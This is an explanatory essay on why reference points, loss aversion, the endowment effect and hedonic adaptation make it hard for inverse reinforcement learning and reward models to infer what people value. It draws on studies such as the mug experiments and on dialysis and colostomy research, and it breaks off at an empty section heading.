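# Reference-dependent human preferences as a problem for learning what people value

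## What a value learner observes, and three meanings of utility

A person has reference-dependent preferences when she judges an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, not only by its level. The reference point, or baseline, may be what she has now, what she expected to get or what she has grown used to. A salary of 50,000 pleases someone who earned 40,000 last year and disappoints someone who earned 60,000, though it buys both of them the same things. Psychologists and economists have studied this pattern for decades, mostly to explain what people buy, sell and risk. It is now also a problem for computer scientists, many of whom build systems that must infer what people value from what they do.

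Value learning is the task of inferring what a person values from choices, ratings or other behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. In chess, a programmer can write the goal down (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and a program can train against that rule until it beats every human player. Most of what people want done has no such rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats an older example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where nobody knows what formula to give it. The designer instead has the system estimate the rule, called a reward function, from human behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome a number, and the system acts to make the total as large as it can.

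### Two ways to infer a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, by searching for one under which that behaviour would have been the best choice. Ng and Russell introduced the problem to computer science in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had independently developed closely related methods, called dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes it then recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on a measure of overall route quality. In both disciplines, more than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour.

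People do not always pick the best option, so most models allow for noise. The usual choice in AI is Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses at length. In this model, the probability that a person makes a choice is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that choice). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

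The second common form, reward modelling, works from pairwise comparisons. Developers of language models rely on it heavily. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparing is easier than scoring: as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the point, a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is the more accurate. To get from picks to scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

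P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are hidden scores. If they are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A is one point ahead, she picks it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is three points ahead, about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the picks in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to a logistic regression on score differences. Only the differences matter, because adding a constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

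With two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Both forms of value learning therefore assume that a person gives each outcome a single score and usually chooses the outcome with the higher score. In language-model work, the score may also depend on the prompt, but it does not normally depend on what the rater had, expected or was used to when she chose.

A value learner that doesn't record a rater's baseline can mistake strong preferences for indifference, even when those preferences are stable at each baseline. Suppose a rater picks A over B nine times in ten when she starts from one baseline, and B over A nine times in ten when she starts from another. If the learner pools equal numbers of comparisons from each baseline, the choices split evenly and it gives A and B the same score.

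Researchers know that the fixed-score assumption is a simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two violations of it, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) and differences in what raters want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that aligning a system with "human rewards" presupposes preferences that stay the same over time and across contexts. Some studies model human error explicitly, but according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the earlier ones still assume that the way a person chooses stays fixed.

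### How utility came to mean choice

The number in a reward function has an older name in economics, utility, whose meaning has changed over time. In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility in terms of pleasure and pain. For at least a century afterwards, many philosophers and economists held that public policy should maximize utility. Bentham hoped social scientists would one day measure people's pleasure and pain from moment to moment and use the results to compare policies.

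That idea lost ground in the early twentieth century. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, say this happened because nobody could measure happiness and economists had come to doubt that people act to maximise it. Economists replaced Bentham's quantity with ordinal utility, a ranking of options that doesn't measure how much better one is than another. Paul Samuelson then argued that an economist could infer the ranking from a person's choices, an approach called revealed preference. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, report the standard defence of the change: feelings are private, so scientists cannot observe them, and they don't need to, because a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose the things that bring them.

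The new meaning let economics stop relying on a doubtful psychology, but it had drawbacks. A ranking doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, although economists later recovered some of that information from choices between gambles. It also gives no way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Loewenstein and Ubel raise a further problem that applies directly to moving baselines. When a person's preferences change, a welfare standard based on preferences cannot evaluate the change without favouring either the earlier preferences or the later ones.

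Defining utility as whatever a person's choices maximise also made "people choose what is best for them" true by definition, rather than a claim that could be false. Suppose a man accepts a job in a burst of enthusiasm and regrets it within the week. By this definition, the job had the higher utility on the day he took it, because he took it, and no later misery can count as evidence against that. Kahneman and colleagues call the claim a "maintained hypothesis", an assumption that economists use to interpret other facts but never test.

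Machine learning adopted this method along with the mathematics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace both inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback to the revealed-preference tradition. The noise term softens the assumption only a little. It allows for random mistakes, but this kind of learner cannot distinguish a mistake that a person makes regularly and in the same direction from something she wants.

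### Decision, experienced, remembered and predicted utility

Kahneman and colleagues tried to make the claim testable again by separating the different meanings of "utility". Their first example is a man with severe amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. Judged by his choices, the two toasters have equal utility, even though his experiences of using them are very different.

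Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, as inferred from those choices. This is what modern economists mean by utility, and it is also what a learner recovers when it fits a reward function to behaviour.

Experienced utility is close to Bentham's sense of the word: how good or bad an outcome feels while the person lives through it, summed over time. It is calculated from instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment, which a researcher can measure by asking the person at the time or, less directly, from physiological signs such as facial expression. Kahneman and colleagues prove that a few conditions determine how the moments add up. The conditions are that adding neutral time changes nothing, that making any moment better never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part of an episode with a better part always improves the episode. Under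 these conditions, the total is the area under the curve of instant utility, after a suitable rescaling of the units. The total therefore depends only on how long the person spends at each level, regardless of order, and adding an unpleasant minute can never improve an experience.

Remembered utility is how good or bad a past experience seems when the person looks back on it. Kahneman and colleagues class it as a second, retrospective measure of experienced utility. It can differ from the sum of the feelings at each moment, so it is clearer to treat it as a separate quantity. They also define predicted utility, a person's belief about how an outcome will feel. Someone deciding whether to repeat an experience relies on what she remembers of it and what she expects next time. If either is wrong, she may not choose what would feel best.

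This does not make experienced utility the true value that choices only approximate. Kahneman and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases where a separate value judgment has already determined that experience is what matters. Loewenstein and Ubel think that experience alone often leaves out too much. People also care about meaning and about being able to do things they may never do, though these may have little effect on their mood.

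### One house, three records

A woman who lives in a small flat near her office buys a larger house that adds half an hour to her commute each way. A system meant to advise her on her next move might have any of three records to learn from.

The sale itself reveals decision utility, because on that day, at that price, she chose the house with its commute over staying in the flat. From thousands of such sales, a learner could estimate how many minutes of travel buyers will accept for an extra room, much as the Google Maps system estimated trade-offs between routes. But the price she paid also reflects her predictions. The sale would look the same whether she foresaw everything correctly or pictured the spare room full of guests and didn't think about the traffic. The record also doesn't show what she was comparing the house with, which might have been the flat or her sister's much bigger place.

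Suppose instead that her phone asks several times a day how she feels. These reports bear on experienced utility. They will probably show a dip at eight in the morning and another at six in the evening, and nothing at all that she would label "house". To get a verdict, a learner has to compare her weeks there with weeks in the flat and add up the difference, and the answer can turn on when it does so. Some invented figures make this plain. Say the extra hour of travel feels two points worse than the hour at home it replaced, and that each of her forty waking hours a week at home feels half a point better than it did in the flat. Over a five-day working week the commute costs 10 points and the house brings in 20, so the move was a good one. If a year later the commute is as bad as ever but the advantage of the house has shrunk to a tenth of a point an hour, the house brings in 4 and the move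 was a mistake. The house is the same in both calculations. (The sums also require that a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale, which is a real demand to make of mood reports.)

After a year, a property website asks her for a review, and she gives the house four stars out of five. Her rating reflects remembered utility, an impression formed from a few occasions, perhaps the first evening in the garden and this morning's traffic jam, rather than a sum over some two thousand hours at home. By now the house may also be her standard for what a home is, so that she remembers the old flat as more cramped than it felt when she lived there. She will rely on impressions like this when she next moves or advises a friend.

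She has been honest throughout, and each record is a sound measure of something. A learner trained on the sale would look for more houses like this one, while one trained on her moods in the second year would send her back towards the office. The review mildly favours the same choice as the sale, but for different reasons.

### The problem stated

The difficulty for value learning rests on four premises.

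1. What people choose depends on a baseline as well as on the outcomes themselves. In particular, people tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.
2. What people feel adapts to a baseline, so that a lasting change in circumstances often matters less to their mood as time passes.
3. What people remember follows neither their choices nor the sum of their feelings exactly.
4. A learner that is to act on a person's values needs one target: a reward function that gives each outcome a single number.

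If all four hold, the same outcome can have several defensible utility values, and whoever builds the learner has to choose which baseline and which of the three signals the reward function should reflect.

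## Reference points: why the same person puts two prices on one thing

The idea that people choose by comparing options with a baseline came out of research on gambles. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) traces it to the economist Harry Markowitz, who suggested in 1952 that people value money as gains and losses from their present wealth rather than as a total. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected people's answers to hypothetical choices between gambles and built prospect theory to fit them.

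### The value function

Prospect theory has at its centre a value function, v, which gives a number to each gain or loss x, counted from the reference point. The function is zero at the reference point itself. It flattens in both directions, so that the step from 10 dollars to 20 counts for more than the step from 110 to 120, for losses as well as for gains. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, and this steepness is loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it this form:

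v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β set how quickly the function flattens. The coefficient λ (lambda) sets how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size, and a person with λ = 1 has no loss aversion.

To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts on a computer. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. With those values, winning 100 dollars has a value of about 58 and losing 100 dollars about −129. Losses also outweighed gains in the students' raw answers. The median student would accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars only when it came with an even chance of winning at least 202 dollars.

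This is a small and unusual sample, and the students received a flat 25 dollars whatever they chose. O'Donoghue and Sprenger add that loss aversion was the part of the theory its inventors were least confident about. Some researchers still doubt that loss aversion is general. Collins discusses critiques by Yechiam and by Gal and Rucker in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*, but they don't fully persuade him.

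### Why diminishing marginal utility is not enough

Economists could already explain caution about money by diminishing marginal utility. Each extra dollar matters less to a person the more she has, so losing 100 dollars hurts a little more than winning 100 dollars helps. But this explanation considers only total wealth, so it predicts the same choice whenever the final amounts are the same, while people can choose differently in those cases.

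Kahneman and Tversky gave people two problems with the same possible final amounts. In one, people imagined receiving 1,000 for sure and then chose between a further 500 and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the other, they imagined receiving 2,000 for sure and then chose between losing 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer 1,500 for certain or an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure gain in the first problem but gambled rather than accept the sure loss in the second. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by a different description of the same options. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people ignored the initial payment and counted gains and losses from their position after receiving it.

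For a more exact test, the 25 students compared an even chance of losing 20 dollars or winning 50 with an even chance of losing 50 dollars or winning some larger sum. Their choices showed how large that sum had to be to make the two gambles equally attractive. The median was 112 dollars, so it took 62 dollars of extra winnings to make up for an extra 30 dollars of possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman then raised each of the fixed amounts by 70 dollars, so that nobody could lose anything. Now it took only 29 dollars more in the high outcome to make up for a low outcome that was 30 dollars worse. Adding 70 dollars hardly changes a student's lifetime wealth, but it moved every outcome above zero, and the extra caution disappeared.

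O'Donoghue and Sprenger also give a mathematical argument, which they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone with ordinary utility over total wealth would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110, no matter how rich she was. Rabin proved that she must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any amount, however large. Her utility function has to bend so sharply to explain the small refusal that large winnings become nearly worthless to her. Loss aversion explains the small refusal without this consequence, because the function bends at the reference point, wherever that is.

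Whether a person accepts a gamble also depends on how many gambles she considers together. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Take a person with λ = 2.5 and, for simplicity, no flattening. One bet scores 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so she declines. Two bets taken together give her a quarter chance of winning 400, a half chance of winning 100 and a quarter chance of losing 200, which scores 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so she accepts. Experiments confirm that people are more willing to take such bets when offered them as a bundle. A value learner that asks about gambles one at a time will therefore infer more caution than one that asks about the whole bundle, even if the person's λ never changes.

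### The mug experiments

Loss aversion also applies to choices that involve no uncertainty. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) extended the theory to ordinary goods and argued that changing the reference point often reverses people's preferences. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with coffee mugs.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) first had 44 students in a Cornell University class trade tokens, each worth a stated sum in cash that differed from student to student. Economic theory predicted 33 trades over three rounds, and the students made 33. The experimenters then gave every other student a mug that sold for 6 dollars at the campus bookstore, and ran four more rounds under the same rules. Because chance had decided who got a mug, about half the mugs should have been sold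 to students who valued them more, which meant 11 trades a round. The students made four, one, two and two trades. In the last round, the median owner wanted 5.25 dollars and the median buyer offered 2.25.

The same students had traded tokens without difficulty, so confusion about the rules or a habit of haggling doesn't explain the missing trades. Kahneman and colleagues ran another version with 59 people in which they drew the price at random, so that no one could influence it. The median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price was $2.25. Economists call this gap the endowment effect. O'Donoghue and Sprenger cite a survey of 50 studies in which the typical selling price was 2.6 times the buying price.

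Franciosi et al. (1996) object that the random-price experiment did not control for income effects, since the sellers had received a free mug and were therefore slightly richer than the buyers. Two further experiments by Kahneman and colleagues deal with this by adding a group of choosers, who owned no mug and decided, at each price, whether they preferred a mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers face the same outcomes, since each goes home with either a mug or the money. In one experiment, with 77 students, the median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. In the other, with 117 participants and the price tags left on the mugs, they were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00.

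An ordinary change of taste doesn't fit these results either. A man who drinks from the same mug for ten years may grow fond of it, and a learner should then update its estimate of what he likes. But the students had owned their mugs for minutes, and only chance separated them from the choosers. Kahneman and colleagues also report an experiment by Knetsch in which students could swap a mug for a bar of Swiss chocolate or the other way round. Of those who started with a mug, 89 per cent ended with one. Of those who started with chocolate, 10 per cent did, against 56 per cent of those who simply chose. (Loss aversion has rivals as an explanation of the gap, but they too have to account for a difference that appears this fast.)

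### What a learner infers from two prices

Suppose gaining a mug is worth 3 dollars to a woman whose λ for mugs is 2. For simplicity, money counts at face value whether she pays it or receives it. Without a mug, she will pay up to 3 dollars for one. Once she owns it, giving it up counts as −6, so she will sell it for no less than 6 dollars.

Suppose a learner uses records of many people like her, at prices spread evenly from 0 to 9 dollars, and models the mug as having one fixed reward. Buyers take the mug below 3 dollars and refuse it above, so with only buyers' records the learner estimates the mug's value at 3 dollars. With only sellers' records, it estimates 6 dollars. The fit is perfect in each case, so the designer gets no sign that anything is missing.

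Suppose instead that half the records come from buyers and half from sellers. Below 3 dollars everyone prefers the mug, and above 6 everyone prefers the money. Between those prices the owners keep their mugs and the others decline to buy, so the choices split evenly. Fitting the Boltzmann rule to these records gives the mug a value of 4.50 dollars and a β of about 1.2 per dollar. The learner therefore infers that people are moderately careless and value the mug at 4.50, even though nobody is careless and the buyers all switch at 3 dollars and the sellers at 6.

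The error matters once the system acts. At a price of 4 dollars, the fitted model gives a 64 per cent chance that a person prefers the mug, although every owner does and no buyer does. An assistant relying on the model would buy the woman a mug for 4 dollars and, if she already had one, sell it for 5, though she would have refused both deals. More data of the same kind would not help, because this gap, unlike random slips, does not average out over many observations. The estimate also depends on who is in the sample, moving towards 6 dollars with more owners and towards 3 with more buyers.

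Recording who owned a mug at the time would remove the false noise. The learner would then predict both prices correctly, but it would have two values for one mug, and the choices alone would not show which one it should act on.

### Where the gap shrinks

Two lines of research that O'Donoghue and Sprenger review suggest that a designer could not correct for ownership by dividing every selling price by the same λ.

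At a sportscard show, the economist John List compared professional dealers with experienced and inexperienced amateurs, using sports memorabilia as well as mugs and candy bars. Inexperienced amateurs showed a clear endowment effect. It was smaller among people who traded more, and the dealers seemed to have none. These results can be reconciled with the Cornell markets, where the gap between owners and buyers persisted over four rounds, because four rounds in a classroom provide little experience compared with years of dealing. Kahneman and colleagues had predicted no effect for goods that people hold only to resell.

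Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that what experimenters say when they hand over a mug, and how they describe and display the options, can suggest to people that they ought to keep it. When Plott and Zeiler varied these details, the size of the gap changed too, and under their full set of controls the gap disappeared.

These results are evidence against the gap being a constant of human nature. They are weaker evidence against reference dependence itself, because experience and experimental procedure may affect the gap by changing the reference point. A dealer who receives a card expects to sell it, so parting with it is no loss to him. A participant may not yet think of a mug as hers if the experimenter has taken care not to emphasize that she owns it. Knetsch and Wong later designed an experiment to change what people expected to take home, and the results fitted this explanation.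 But a researcher who can choose the reference point after seeing the data can explain almost any result, so the theory needs a rule that fixes the reference point in advance.

### Expectations as the reference point

Köszegi and Rabin (2004), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a working paper that they published in revised form in 2006, supply such a rule. In their model the reference point is what the person recently expected to happen. They also split decision utility into two parts, and in the simplest case, with one good and no uncertainty, the formula is

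u(c given r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what the person gets and r is what she expected. The term m(c) is intrinsic utility, which Köszegi and Rabin call consumption utility. For the mug, this is the utility of using it tomorrow morning. The term μ is gain-loss utility, which depends on how far m(c) is above or below m(r). Most applications use a version in which μ multiplies a gain by η and a loss by ηλ, where η is the weight of gain-loss utility relative to intrinsic utility. With several goods, the person calculates these terms for each good separately and then adds them up.

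Köszegi and Rabin keep the intrinsic part because people care about more than gains and losses. Their example is someone whose reference point is one quart of water less than he needs to survive. Gaining a quart would save his life, while losing one would make little difference, so the gain matters more to him than the loss.

The model gives the mug prices directly. Suppose a mug has an intrinsic value of $3, η is 1 and λ is 3.

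- An owner who expects to keep her mug gets 3 if she does. If she sells at price p, she gets p, plus p again as a gain, minus 9 for the loss of the mug. She sells when 2p − 9 is at least 3, that is, at 6 dollars or more.
- A chooser counts both the mug and the cash as gains, so the doubling cancels out and she switches at 3 dollars.
- A buyer who did not expect to buy gets 3 from the mug and 3 more as a gain, while the price counts once as money spent and three times as a loss. She buys when 6 − 4p is at least 0, that is, at 1.50 dollars or less.

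In this calculation, the seller's price is twice the chooser's, and the chooser's is twice the buyer's. The experiment with price tags came close, with ratios of 2.0 and 1.75. Without price tags, the ratios were about 2.3 and 1.1, as if people felt the loss of a mug but hardly minded paying. According to O'Donoghue and Sprenger, economists took the early results as a sign that loss aversion for money may be weak or absent. The calculation also shows that λ is not the same quantity in every model. Here λ had to be 3 for the selling price to be twice the intrinsic value, because part of the mug's value lies outside the gain-loss term.

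If expectations set the reference point, a person can have two prices for a mug without ever owning one. Suppose the same woman sets out for the shop expecting to buy a mug at price p. Buying it gives her 3 − p, with no gain or loss. Going home without it now counts as losing a mug and gaining some money, which comes to p − 9. She therefore buys at any price up to 6 dollars. If she had expected to buy nothing, she would pay at most 1.50. At any known price in between, she does whichever she expected to do. Köszegi and Rabin later proposed that people choose the plan that is best for them overall among those they would actually carry out. In this example, she would plan to buy at up to 3 dollars, which is the mug's intrinsic value. A learner that could count on such planning would recover intrinsic utility from purchases alone, but only if she correctly foresees the price and her own behaviour.

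### Four baselines for one pay rise

Kahneman and Tversky usually took the reference point to be the status quo, but allowed that people sometimes measure from an expectation or an aspiration. Köszegi and Rabin reply that nearly all the experiments on the status quo fit expectations equally well, since people in a laboratory normally expect to keep what they have. The status quo and the expectation are different reference points when someone expects a change.

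Köszegi and Rabin's example is an employee who confidently expects a 10 per cent rise and may take a 5 per cent rise as a loss. Suppose she earned 50,000 and now gets 52,500. She had set herself a target of 52,000, and a colleague in the same job has just gone up to 53,500. The last column assumes λ = 2 and no flattening.

| Reference point | Level | The new salary is | Gain-loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
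| Status quo (her old salary) | 50,000 | a gain of 2,500 | +2,500 |
| Expectation | 55,000 | a loss of 2,500 | −5,000 |
| Aspiration (her target) | 52,000 | a gain of 500 | +500 |
| Other people's outcomes | 53,500 | a loss of 1,000 | −2,000 |

The rise differs in sign as well as size across the four baselines. If she resigns the following week, a learner that uses her expectations as the baseline can attribute the decision to the disappointing rise, while one that uses the status quo must attribute it to something other than pay, or to error.

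Evidence for aspirations as reference points comes mainly from people who decide each day how long to work. Camerer and colleagues found in 1997 that New York cab drivers worked fewer hours on days when their hourly earnings were higher, as if they stopped on reaching a daily target. O'Donoghue and Sprenger point out that the study calculated hourly earnings by dividing the day's takings by the hours worked, so errors in the recorded hours could produce the same pattern. Fehr and Goette avoided this problem by raising bicycle messengers' pay in an experiment. The messengers took on more shifts but earned less in each, and their loss aversion, which was measured separately, predicted the drop. Comparison with other people is usually covered by different models, such as those of inequity aversion. O'Donoghue and Sprenger leave these out of their survey because they are not framed in terms of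 gains and losses.

Theorists are still trying to derive the reference point instead of assuming it. In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, Charles-Cadogan (2026) proposes a model of risky choice in which the reference point is the level that maximises a particular combination of gain and loss utility. The loss-aversion index, λ, is then the ratio of the slopes of the two utility curves, and it rises as the possible outcomes spread further apart. This result holds only within a restricted class of models, and part of the dependence on spread is assumed. Charles-Cadogan adds a candidate for the reference point but does not claim to replace prospect theory or the Köszegi-Rabin model. He also describes a rival from 2024, cautious utility, which derives the endowment effect from the assumption that people are unsure of their own trade-offs and judge by the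 most pessimistic of them. If λ does rise with spread, a learner could not estimate it from bets of a few dollars and use the same figure when advising someone on her pension.

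## Hedonic adaptation: why felt happiness and stated wishes come apart

Feelings have a baseline too, and it tends to follow a person's circumstances. Psychologists call the result hedonic adaptation. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) defines it as a reduction in the emotional intensity of good and bad circumstances, and reviews research on noise, imprisonment, bereavement and disability, and on food, erotic images, wealth and cosmetic surgery. Adaptation is why the house buyer's later moods could fail to match her choice, and a simple model shows how large the mismatch can be.

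### A baseline that follows the level

Let r be the level of a person's circumstances in a given year, in units of how good they are, and let b be the level she is used to. What she feels is the difference:

f = r − b

At the end of the year, her baseline moves part of the way towards the level she has just lived at:

b(next) = b + a(r − b)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. At a = 0 she never gets used to anything, and at a = 1 she gets used to everything within a year.

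The term r − b in the second formula is the feeling f, so the baseline moves each year by a times that year's feeling. Over a life, these yearly movements add up to the distance between the first baseline and the last. Dividing by a gives the sum of the feelings:

total felt reward = (final baseline − first baseline) / a

With a = 0.2, a lasting gain of 10 a year feels like 10 in the first year, 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third and 1.3 in the tenth. After forty years the baseline has risen by almost exactly 10, so the felt gains add up to 10/0.2, or about 50. A learner that counts levels would value the same gain at 10 in each of the forty years, for a total of 400.

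The model has some odd consequences. If the gain arrives thirty years late, the person has the benefit for ten years instead of forty, but her total felt reward falls only from 50 to about 45. An illness that lowers her level by 10 for twenty years and then disappears for the remaining twenty reduces the total by less than 1 point, because her relief at recovering almost cancels her earlier distress, yet few people would consider twenty years of illness so minor.

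The order of events also matters. The table shows someone who adapts faster, with a = 0.5 and a starting baseline of 0, experiencing the same five levels in opposite orders.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising level | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Felt reward | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.875 | 16.1 |
| Falling level | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
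| Felt reward | 10 | 3 | −0.5 | −2.25 | −3.125 | 7.1 |

A system that maximised felt reward over these five years would introduce improvements gradually, even if it could provide the best level from the start. Part of the advantage comes from stopping the count at year 5. The person's baseline is 8.1 after the rising sequence and 3.6 after the falling one. If she then lives at a level of 6 for a long time, she feels disappointed after the first sequence and pleased after the second, and both totals end up at 12.

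So far the model assumes that feelings eventually return all the way to neutral. To allow for partial adaptation, let the person subtract only a share k of her baseline:

f = r − kb = (1 − k)r + k(r − b)

The rewritten form has a part that lasts and a part that fades. It resembles Köszegi and Rabin's split between intrinsic utility and gain-loss utility, except that it describes feelings rather than choices. With a = 0.2 and k = 0.8, the lasting gain of 10 is worth 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 50 = 120 over forty years, and a thirty-year delay now removes more than half of that. Under full adaptation, the total is 50. Halving the speed a raises it to about 98, while halving the share k raises it to 225, so over a long life the completeness of adaptation matters more than its speed.

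### How far people adapt

The best-known evidence for near-complete adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, published by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman in 1978. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the paralysed group at 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday activities than the comparison group did.

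Later retellings often exaggerate the result. The paralysed group scored almost a full point below the comparison group, so the figures don't show complete adaptation to paralysis. The study also measured each person only once, so we don't know how happy the winners were before they won. With 22 winners, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the money.

Panel studies avoid the first of these problems by questioning the same people every year, so that some of them become disabled or lose their jobs during the study. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas used two such national panels to follow 679 and 272 people for several years before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. Lucas and three colleagues had earlier studied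 unemployment in a German panel of more than 24,000 people over fifteen years. Those who lost their jobs became less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their earlier level, even after finding work again.

The unemployment result is a problem for the simple model at any value of k. Under that model, someone who returns to her old level with a lowered baseline should feel better than before, at least for a while, but these people felt worse. Perhaps their new jobs were worse than their old ones, or perhaps unemployment does harm that continues after people find work.

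Money also has longer-lasting effects than the 1978 study suggested. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Because chance determined who won, this is much stronger evidence than the 1978 study's comparison of 22 winners with other people. The results also suggest that people's judgments of their lives may adapt less than their feelings do.

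To separate how people feel from how they judge their lives, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues sampled the moods of 49 kidney patients and 49 healthy people (*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, 2005). The healthy people were of the same sex and race as the patients and of similar age and education. The patients had kidney failure and spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filtered their blood. They also had to keep to a strict diet. On average, they had lived this way for 3.3 years.

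Dialysis patients and healthy people carried a palmtop computer for a week. For most participants, it beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute stretch of the day, and they recorded their mood just before the beep on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The groups also gave similar answers about nine specific emotions, pain and tiredness. In a separate task, healthy people imagined being on dialysis and underestimated how good their mood would be.

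Riis and colleagues conclude that the patients had largely, if not completely, adapted. The mood data are consistent with anything from no difference between the patients and the healthy group to a gap of about 0.3 points on the 4-point range. The study compared patients with other people instead of following them from before their illness, and only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part. When asked about their lives as a whole, the patients were nearly as satisfied as the healthy group (1.1 against 1.3, on a scale from −3 to 3). This seems to contradict Lucas, although a study of 49 pairs could have missed a drop at the lower end of his range.

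Loewenstein and Ubel accept that adaptation is neither universal nor complete, but they think it is strong enough that most circumstances affect well-being much less than a person's genes do. A value learner can't use one value of k for everything, because some changes eventually have almost no effect on people's moods, while others, such as losing a job, seem to have a lasting effect.

### Eighteen months to be rid of a colostomy

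In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. In research by Loewenstein, Ubel and others, colostomy patients reported moods similar to those of people without colostomies. The researchers then asked the patients to imagine that they had ten years left to live, and to say how much of that time they would give up to live the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months.

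Health economists call this method the time trade-off. Someone who is indifferent between 120 months with a colostomy and 102 months without one values a month with a colostomy at 102/120, or 85 per cent, of a healthy month. If the figure were based on patients' moods, it would be close to 100 per cent. A patient who wanted only to feel as good as possible for as long as possible would therefore be giving up 18 months of pleasant life for almost no improvement in mood.

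Dialysis patients have expressed even stronger wishes. Loewenstein and Ubel cite a study from 1976 in which many were willing to give up over half their remaining years to have normal kidneys again, which implies that they valued a month on dialysis at less than half a healthy one. (The patients whose moods Riis and colleagues sampled were different people, treated almost thirty years later, so the two findings don't describe one group.)

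The data from these patients quantify a conflict between mood and time trade-offs that a value learner cannot avoid. A health system that allocated money by mood would have little reason to pay for reversing colostomies or preventing kidney failure. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that it might even count an increase in paraplegia as no loss of welfare. If the system used time trade-offs instead, it would treat the same conditions as serious harms.

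The 18 months is a hypothetical answer, and it also depends on which reference point the patients used. If they took their present condition as the baseline, the months counted as a loss and normal bowel function as a gain. Loss aversion would then make them offer fewer months than the operation was worth to them. If they still compared themselves with their former health, the colostomy still counted as a loss, which restoring their health would remove. In that case, they may have adapted emotionally to the bag but still made choices relative to their former health.

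Whether feelings adapt at all may depend on what people expect. In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed patients with permanent or reversible colostomies for six months, starting a week after the operation. They predicted that the patients with no prospect of reversal would adapt more fully and become happier, and they found adaptation only in that group. This fits the idea that expectations set the reference point, since a patient who expects to recover has a reason to keep comparing her life with being healthy. It also means that *a* has no single value even for one medical condition. Mood is therefore a strange guide for an adviser, since the patients with better prospects felt worse.

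### Are the good moods real?

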